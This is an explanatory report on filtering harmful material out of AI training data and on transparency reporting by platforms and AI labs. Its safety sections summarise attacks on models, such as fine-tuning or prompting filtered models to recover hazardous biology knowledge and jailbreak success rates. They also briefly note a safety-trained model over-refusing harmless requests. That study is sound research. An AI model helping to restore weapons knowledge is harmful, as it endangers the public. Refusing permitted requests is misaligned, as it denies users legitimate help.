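Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on versions of C4 that had not been filtered with Google's word list. They scored each page for toxicity with Perspective and removed pages above one of five thresholds. For one further model, they used the inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages. They then fine-tuned every model on the same question-answering tasks.

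| Pages removed | Share of data left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |

The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The model with the inverse filter recognised it best on every test set. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of toxicity before testing them, but this did not make up for what the heavily filtered models had missed in pretraining.

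Having less data may not fully explain the drop in question answering, because models trained on the 46% of C4 that passed a quality filter answered slightly better than models trained on the full corpus. This suggests that the toxic pages were more useful than the low-quality ones. On average, highly toxic pages in C4 were two and a half times as long as other pages and scored higher for quality. The evidence that filtering made the models' writing less toxic is a little circular, because Perspective scores determined both which pages were removed and how toxic the output was rated.

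Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to make it behave well, so perhaps it should see some abuse during pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, to a fixed amount of C4. They trained models of about a billion parameters on mixtures containing between 0% and 25% 4chan data.

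They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers trained simple classifiers to find the direction in that activity that best separated toxic from harmless text, then pushed the model the other way. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10%. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and cover two sets of prompts. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means steering has damaged its general ability.

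| Model | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| No 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

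Before steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it became much less toxic than the clean model, and the two lost almost the same amount of general ability. Its advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. In the last two rows, where the two models had lost about the same amount of general ability, the 4chan model did far better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on the other.

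Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts, which occurs because a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept that is rare in the training data overlaps heavily with unrelated ones, so suppressing it disturbs them too. In a toy model with four internal dimensions, a pattern overlapped less with the others as the researchers added more examples of it.

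Adding 4chan data also improved the results of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, toxicity on Toxigen was 27.5 with 10% 4chan data and 38.9 with none. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gained much less, scoring 37.6 with the 4chan data and 39.3 without it. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data, and the researchers advise developers to find their own percentage by experiment.

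The paper also reports that the steered 4chan model resisted deliberate attacks better than the steered clean model. Attackers succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean one, but a gap of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

The experiment undermines the assumption that each abusive page a filter removes makes the finished model safer. But the models were small, Perspective again graded the results, and the clean corpus was C4, from which Google's word list had already removed much abuse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone who starts from ordinary web pages should add 4chan. Developers who release a model for anyone to download have a further problem, because users can switch the steering off and get the more toxic version.

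### Weapons knowledge

A model can be abusive using ordinary words, but it can't easily reconstruct an obscure laboratory procedure it has never read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference explains why experiments on filtering seem to conflict. On this account, some exposure to bad examples may help curb tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to assist with a crime. Precise scientific knowledge, however, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them doesn't acquire it.

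In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed pages about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered documents. They tested both on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

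The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. The filter therefore removed 2.9 of those 8.7 points, or 33%. With an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from just under 30% to almost 40%. The filtered model had no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose, code and school-level science.

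The percentage is hard to interpret because the unfiltered model's score was so low. Some of the test's questions can also be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, higher than either of Anthropic's models scored on the whole test. If some of the 8.7 points came from such shortcuts, the filter removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

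Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written policy, was their best classifier at separating harmful test documents from harmless ones. It was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they tried using it to recheck pages that a smaller classifier had flagged. The combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it, so they used the smaller classifier alone. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

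O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filter's effect lasts. The team came from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anyone who downloads a model can keep training it, and earlier safeguards usually failed after a few hundred steps of further training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and deliberately removed too much from the training data. Their strong filter used a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. It dropped any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the corpus.

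In a weaker version of the filter, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining. It classified almost half of them as harmless, which cut removals in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0% of documents. Even so, the strongly filtered model did not do noticeably worse on general tests, including school and university biology. This crude word list did much less visible damage than the one used for C4, though the researchers warn that standard benchmarks may miss some of the damage.

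The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge an answer without seeing the alternatives. They remained far behind the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Extra training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard the team had added after pretraining.

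The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

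In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented computing, provided the attacker already has the text and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them also at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. The widest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the data.

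Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on others. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. Models trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two groups improved equally.

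However, the drop in score varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The score for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018. A developer who checked only the average would have overestimated the protection against misuse involving flu.

The protection could also be removed cheaply. Training the largest model on the missing proteins restored its general performance on viral sequences for $47 to $79 of computing. Recovery cost more for larger models, so filtering might be a serious obstacle for models larger than those the team tested. But most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find the data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar judgement when they released their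 models and code but not the documents their filter had removed.

### When a low threshold is worth it

Suppose a classifier gives a calibrated probability *p* that a page is harmful. Let *M* be the loss from missing a harmful page, and *D* the loss from dropping a harmless one. Keeping the page has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and removing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Removing it is better when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *M*).

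If removing a harmless page is as bad as keeping a harmful one, the builder should remove pages with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If keeping a harmful page is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%, and the builder should remove even some pages that are almost certainly harmless. Real classifier scores, such as Perspective's, are seldom accurate probabilities, so builders can't use these thresholds directly. The harm from removing a page also varies, because losing it matters much more when only ten pages on its subject remain than when thousands do.

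The case for a low threshold is strongest for detailed knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction. *M* is enormous, few ordinary tasks depend on this knowledge, and the experiments showed little damage to neighbouring science. The case is stronger still for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it later.

Phone numbers and home addresses justify a low threshold for a different reason. A model gains almost nothing from memorising them, so *D* is close to zero, especially if the builder masks these details and keeps the rest of the page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model whose developers removed sexual material and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. They left filters for individual harms for future work.

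Insults and hateful language usually need a high threshold for removal. One more abusive page among billions hardly changes a model, later training can correct much of the resulting behaviour, and a model needs examples to recognise abuse. Filters also wrongly remove a disproportionate amount of text by some groups, such as speakers of African American Language (AAL), which raises *D*. The worst material may still be worth removing. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, removing only the 2% of the corpus that scored above 0.95 for toxicity did not reduce question-answering performance on average.

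### Alternatives to deletion

A threshold forces a choice between two outcomes. Platforms long ago added others, and corpus builders have comparable options.

| On a platform | In training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a post to fewer people | Giving a document less weight, or more weight to others | Can't bring back what a filter has removed |
| A warning label | A tag that marks a passage as harmful | The model still learns the content |
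| A note that adds context | A rewritten version of the document | The rewrite can lose or change facts |
| Muting a word or blurring part of a picture | Masking single tokens | Needs a very precise classifier |
| An age limit | A fuller model for vetted users only | Someone has to vet the users |

Measures milder than deletion can also be wrong, and they attract less scrutiny. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that since June 2020 the published appeals total has counted only appeals against video removals, which excludes other appeals, such as those against age restrictions.

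### Reweighting the images for DALL·E 2

The best-documented example of reweighting training data began as a fix for a side effect of filtering. After OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, it found that the word "woman" had become 14% less frequent in the remaining captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave much the same explanation.

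If the captions had originally mentioned men and women equally often, the filter would have reduced women's overall share from 50% to just under 48%. That seems far too little to explain why an earlier model trained on filtered images drew almost only men for "a ceo". The filter may have removed many more images of women from some categories than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. Counting words across a whole corpus can miss a problem that is obvious in the model's output.

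OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. A filter removes half of the cat photos and three quarters of the dog photos, so two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Counting each dog photo twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the original dataset rather than the filtered one. It then weighted each image by that probability divided by the probability that the image came from the filtered dataset. In the pet example, dogs make up half of the original photos and a third of the filtered ones, so an ideal classifier would give a dog photo a 60% chance of being from the original set, for a weight of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A cat photo would get 43% and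 a weight of 0.75, so each dog photo again counts twice as much as each cat photo.

OpenAI kept this classifier weak because a powerful one might have learned exactly which images the filter rejects, rather than detecting broad categories that had become rarer. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the examples that had revealed the bias.

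A text corpus could use the same method. The word list for C4 removed 42% of pages in AAL and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Weighting the remaining pages by about 1.72 and 1.07, respectively, would restore the original balance between the two. But the remaining AAL pages would be unrepresentative at any weight, because the list removed every page with a listed word, including pages that used a reclaimed slur affectionately.

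High weights may also make a model more likely to reproduce its training data. Giving a document a weight of four is much like including it four times, and OpenAI found in the same project that its models tended to reproduce images that had many near-copies in the data. Reweighting therefore works best when a filter has removed somewhat too much of a group, but not nearly all of it. The builder also has to keep the unfiltered data, or at least a sample, to know the original balance.

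### Tags and rewritten pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept much of the harmful text that others would delete but changed how they presented it to their model. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Those mistakes do less damage when a flagged page gets a tag or a new version than when it is deleted.

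The team inserted the tag, a special marker, into harmful passages during pretraining so that the model would learn to associate it with such text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure favours continuations that the tag is unlikely to follow. The team found that harmless fine-tuning could remove the association if they taught it only after pretraining.

The team used a language model to rewrite harmful pages as podcasts, lessons and other formats that explain the harm, producing over 100 billion tokens of new text. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Together, these measures reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against their 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did about as well on standard tests as before, but it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

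The paper's example shows what rewriting can lose. The original page has a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption saying that there were three Black victims and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The part of the conversation printed in the paper leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade. It also describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The rewrite is gentler, but it is a worse historical account than the original, which was already factual.

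Rewriting the survivor's account of a racist neighbour could similarly replace her testimony with a language model's summary, whereas a tag would preserve her own words and flag the quotations for the model.

Neither method is enough for weapons. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on tagged text still acquires the knowledge, and a determined user may get it out. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping to teach a model the wrong facts. Adding these papers worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology helped the models guess well.

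Good examples may do more than deletion to improve a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved models more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved AI, and it suggests combining good examples, added context and selective filtering. Timing also seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found a benefit from introducing safety measures early, either at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

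### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole page to remove one paragraph also discards the rest of the text, but keeping the page can leave in what the filter was meant to remove. GPT-2's developers selected English pages for its training, yet the model learned some French from phrases quoted in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Anthropic researcher Neil Rathi and independent researcher Alec Radford therefore tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole pages.

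The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They tried to remove it from a model while keeping closely related subjects such as biology, and they tested two methods. With masking, the model reads a medical token as part of the sentence, but training doesn't reward it for predicting that token. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

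The classifier had to use context to label each token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. To get training labels, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, and selected 600 that another model had described as medical. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce these labels with less compute.

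For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering documents did. Among the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the medical ability of a token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and that of a document-filtered model with about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and gave mostly useless answers to health questions, but did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects further from medicine.

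After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it rarely refused ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents distinguished the two poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

This seems to contradict the finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the tasks. A model that has never learned medicine can recognise a medical question because it is unfamiliar. Toxic remarks consist largely of familiar words, so a model has to learn what makes a particular combination abusive. The same reasoning implies that filtered models would have difficulty telling medical topics apart, and Rathi and Radford confirmed that theirs were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious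 disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole subject but would struggle to make it refuse only part of one.

Masking might suit the survivor's account well. The slur would stay in the training text, so the model could learn from her whole story, but training would not teach it to produce the word. The experiment covered medicine, and nobody has shown that masking works for slurs. A classifier that mistakes AAL for abuse would also mask AAL vocabulary, just as a deletion filter with the same flaw would remove it.

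Token filtering also depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted a small share of them, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and using a larger model, since a large enough model can relearn ordinary subjects from the remaining text. But lower thresholds made the models somewhat worse at everything, which is the trade-off that token filtering was supposed to ease.

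They recommend filtering as one safeguard among several, and they accept that it can block good uses of knowledge along with bad ones. A company that keeps control of its model could offer the filtered version to the public and train the missing knowledge back into a second version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. It would then need a fair way to decide who qualifies.

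## What do transparency reports measure, and what would training data need?

A developer choosing between deleting, tagging and masking text needs to know how often each method goes wrong and whose writing it affects. Platforms have published figures on their enforcement since 2018, and the European Union now requires them to. AI labs publish almost no figures on their filters, even though California and the EU have begun to require public accounts of training data. The platforms' experience is a useful guide to which figures to demand from labs, because readers can learn very little about mistakes from several of the best-known platform figures.

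### From government requests to enforcement figures

Google published the first prominent transparency report in 2010. It gave the number of government requests for users' data and for the removal of content. Facebook followed in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made people wonder how much data companies were handing over. By 2023, the digital rights group Access Now had counted more than 85 internet and telecoms companies that had issued such reports.

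The early reports gave the number of removal requests governments had sent, but not the number of posts platforms had deleted under their own rules, which was far larger.

That changed in the spring of 2018. YouTube reported in April that it had removed about 8.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2017, and that software had flagged 6.7 million of them first. In its first enforcement report, published in May, Facebook said it had removed 2.5 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2018.

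### What the headline figures hide

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | Posts or videos the platform took down | Harmful posts it missed, and which removals were wrong |
| Share found automatically | Removed posts that software found before any user reported them | Harmful posts that nobody found |
| Prevalence | Share of views that went to rule-breaking posts | Wrongful removals, and who saw the harmful posts |
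| Violative view rate | YouTube's version of prevalence, for videos | The same |

Removal counts are easy to publish but hard to interpret. Facebook's count for hate speech rose from 2.5 million in early 2018 to 26.9 million in the last quarter of 2020. Users might have posted more hate speech, Facebook might have improved its detection software, or it might have widened its rules or lowered its threshold for removal. YouTube's removals nearly doubled in 2020 mainly because its reviewers were at home.

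The share found automatically differs from recall because it counts only the content the platform removed, not everything that broke the rules. Facebook's figure for hate speech rose from 38% to 97% over the same period. If users post 1,000 hateful messages, software finds and removes 39, and a user's report leads to the removal of one more, then software found 97.5% of what the platform removed, but the platform removed only 4% of the hateful messages. Facebook's real position may have been similar. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in which Facebook's staff estimated that the company was removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Facebook replied that it also reduced the reach of posts it didn't remove, and that prevalence was the better measure.

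Prevalence is better because it also covers harmful posts that the software missed. Facebook first published it for hate speech in late 2020, reporting 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000 views. YouTube followed in April 2021 with its violative view rate, which was 0.16–0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63–0.72% three years earlier.

But an average over a whole platform can hide a serious problem in one part of it. If 1% of views are in a language where 5% of views go to rule-breaking posts, and the rate everywhere else is 0.1%, the overall figure is only about 0.15%. Prevalence also gives little weight to a threat that only its target sees, because it counts as a single view.

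None of these figures counts over-removal. YouTube could have brought its violative view rate close to zero by deleting most of its videos. Auditing doesn't solve this problem. The accountancy firm EY examined Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly, which means that Meta calculated them as it had described, not that it chose the right figures.

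### The Santa Clara Principles and the Digital Services Act

In May 2018, between YouTube's report and Facebook's, a group of academics and digital rights organisations, including the EFF, issued the Santa Clara Principles. The group called on platforms to notify users of removals, offer appeals, and publish the numbers of posts removed and accounts suspended, broken down by the rule violated, the format, the source of the complaint and the location of the users.

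This first version included little about accuracy. A 2021 revision added requests for the outcomes of appeals, the number of mistakes that companies had corrected without an appeal, and the accuracy of automated systems, including how it differed by language and type of content. Several large platforms endorsed the principles but had no obligation to publish the figures.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made much of this a legal requirement. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. For years every company chose its own format, which made reports hard to compare, so the European Commission introduced common templates. The first reports to use them appeared in early 2026. Anthropic filed one because some of its services fall under the Act. Its *EU Digital Services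 Act Transparency Report* covers the systems that detect illegal and policy-violating content in those services and gives the figures in completed templates. Anthropic publishes nothing comparable about its training data filters.

The DSA also created a public database of individual decisions. Since September 2023 the largest platforms have had to submit a "statement of reasons" each time they restrict a post in the EU, listing the rule or law the post broke, the type of restriction and whether software was involved. The database soon held billions of these statements, and nearly all of them cite a platform's own terms rather than a law.

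Researchers quickly found problems with the data. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million decisions from the first two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported using no automation. One of the most common reasons platforms gave for their decisions was that a post fell outside the "scope of the platform's service", which could mean almost anything.

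In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, X's most of all. They blamed both the platforms and the database, because its categories didn't always fit the decisions platforms had to report.

These studies could only compare the platforms' claims with one another, because the database doesn't include the content that the platforms restricted. Researchers can use it to count removals, but not to check whether they were correct. A few thousand removed posts, with their text, would be better evidence of accuracy than the whole database.

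### Evelyn Douek's criticism

The law professor Evelyn Douek has called much of this reporting "transparency theater". In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, a 2022 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Douek argued that lawmakers picture moderation as a series of separate rulings on posts, like a court's, and so demand more notices, appeals and counts. But a platform makes its most important choices earlier, when it writes its rules, sets its thresholds and decides how many reviewers to hire for each language. Any system at this scale will make mistakes, so outsiders need to know which mistakes the company chose to risk, and why.

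Douek proposed that regulators examine those earlier choices. Platforms would publish their moderation plans and later report whether they had followed them. They would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations.

One objection to Douek's argument is that the counts have had some value. Meta's prevalence figures, though flawed, gave outsiders something to compare with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's findings. Another objection is that a person whose account has disappeared cares about that one decision, however sensible the system behind it. This second objection is much weaker for training data, where losing a single page harms almost nobody and the damage comes from patterns, so Douek's argument suits filters better than it suits the platforms it was written about.

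### What California requires

California's training data law, AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111), took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the training data, covering twelve items. Most concern ownership, size, copyright, personal information and dates. Only the ninth is about filtering. It requires the developer to state whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. The developer need not state what it removed, how much, or how often its filtering was wrong.

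The law is also weak because it doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, as Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's models in fewer than 300 words. For the ninth item, OpenAI wrote, "We use a variety of techniques to process our datasets", and said the purpose was to improve performance and accuracy. It mentioned steps to reduce personal information but no filter for harmful content. The summary refers readers to the system cards for more information, but the passage on training data in the GPT-6 Astra card mentions no such filter either.

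Anthropic's answer is longer and addresses the items one at a time. *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's comparison of the two documents, reports that Anthropic wrote that it uses "tools and processes" to obscure sensitive data where appropriate, and that later training reduces the personal information in its models' answers. Neither company named any datasets.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, suspects that Anthropic had Claude write the document, but the errors and omissions Johnston found in it matter more. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion two years earlier. For the dates of data collection, it referred readers to its system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 didn't contain them. Johnston also complains that Anthropic didn't explain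 how it filters its data, but accepts that the law is partly to blame. The law requires developers to disclose when they first used a dataset, but not whether it contained material on biological weapons or how they removed it. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

### xAI's lawsuit

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. xAI argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, which amounts to taking its property without compensation, and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company has appealed.

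The appeal could affect transparency laws well beyond one state. Lawyers who filed a brief in the case argue in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* that any transparency law Congress passes would probably face the same challenge.

An earlier case suggests the risk is real, particularly for rules about harmful content. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The social network X, which xAI later bought, sued. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, and the state agreed the following year not to enforce them. A law that made labs publish their definition of hate speech, or even how much of it they had removed, could meet the same objection in the United States.

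Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a toxicity filter's error rate, because publishing the rate wouldn't reveal where the data came from or how to build a better model.

### One field in the EU's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has sections on the developer and model, the sources of the data, and how the developer processed it. The last section has a field headed "Removal of illegal content", where the developer gives a "general description of measures taken".

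This field covers only part of what filters remove. Most pornography is legal in the EU, as are many insults and nearly all medical writing. Word lists and toxicity classifiers make many of their mistakes on this kind of material. A developer could use the optional field for other information about data processing to describe how it filters legal content. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in that field in its summary for GPT-6 Astra. Google left it blank in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

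| Document | Harmful material it names | Methods it names | Amount removed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's California summary | None | "A variety of techniques" | No | No |
| OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | Illegal content | Keyword rules, matching of known files and classifiers, which it "may" use | No | No |
| Google's EU summary for Gemini 3 Pro | Pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material, which it "may" filter | "Safety filtering" | No | No |

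Google is more specific about subjects, while OpenAI is more specific about methods. OpenAI reports filtering text, images, audio and video for "safety" but never explains what it considered unsafe.

The word "may" leaves readers unsure whether the companies did any of this for a particular model. Google could be using it honestly, since its summary covers everything from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the filters could have differed between models. But OpenAI's summary covers a single model, and the company must know which methods it used.

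EU law requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation software is in each official language. A developer that uses similar software to delete even a million pages from a training corpus need only describe the removal in general terms, and only if the pages were illegal.

### Published summaries and their grades

The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to publish one. For the first year, the Commission couldn't penalise anyone for failing to publish.

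In January 2026, two researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and a colleague at Mozilla looked for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) therefore assessed four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that wasn't labelled as a summary.

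They broke the form down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given its name and contact details, and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They gave more important checks more weight and used the scores to produce separate ratings for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

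| Model | Data processing: transparency | Overall transparency | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | 98.7% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria | 100% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 92% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft lost marks for leaving out whole sections and giving irrelevant answers. In response to the form's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information.

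The overall scores need some caution because they don't match the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe, which is to average the section scores. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, not the published 86%, and Bielik's average about 83%, not the published 71%. Using the stated method would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3, but the large gap between Phi-4 and the others would remain.

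A high score also doesn't mean that a filter works well. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing, and some of those are about copyright. They test whether the developer answered the form's questions, and the form has no question about mistakes. The Apertus team deservedly earned 100% for this section, but its toxicity filter removes a fixed share of documents, whether or not they are toxic.

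The leading labs began publishing summaries as enforcement approached. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its newest model, Claude Opus 5, is dated 23 July, the day it released the model.

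Counts of public summaries by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) show how much the threat of fines achieved. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August. By early December, AIAL had found 80 and graded 64 of them, and it listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
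| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Enforcement has led to more documents, but those from the largest companies are not yet good. AI Accountability Lab complained in August that developers named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, and that none had listed the websites they crawled, although the form asks for them. It also found that xAI's summary for Grok listed no relevant measures in the section on illegal content, not even the removal of child sexual abuse material. The Commission's AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

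### Will Orr's argument about reasons

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, had similar findings before enforcement began. In December 2025 the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the index, notes that Anthropic's documents describe its web crawler but don't identify specific sources of data for Claude 4.

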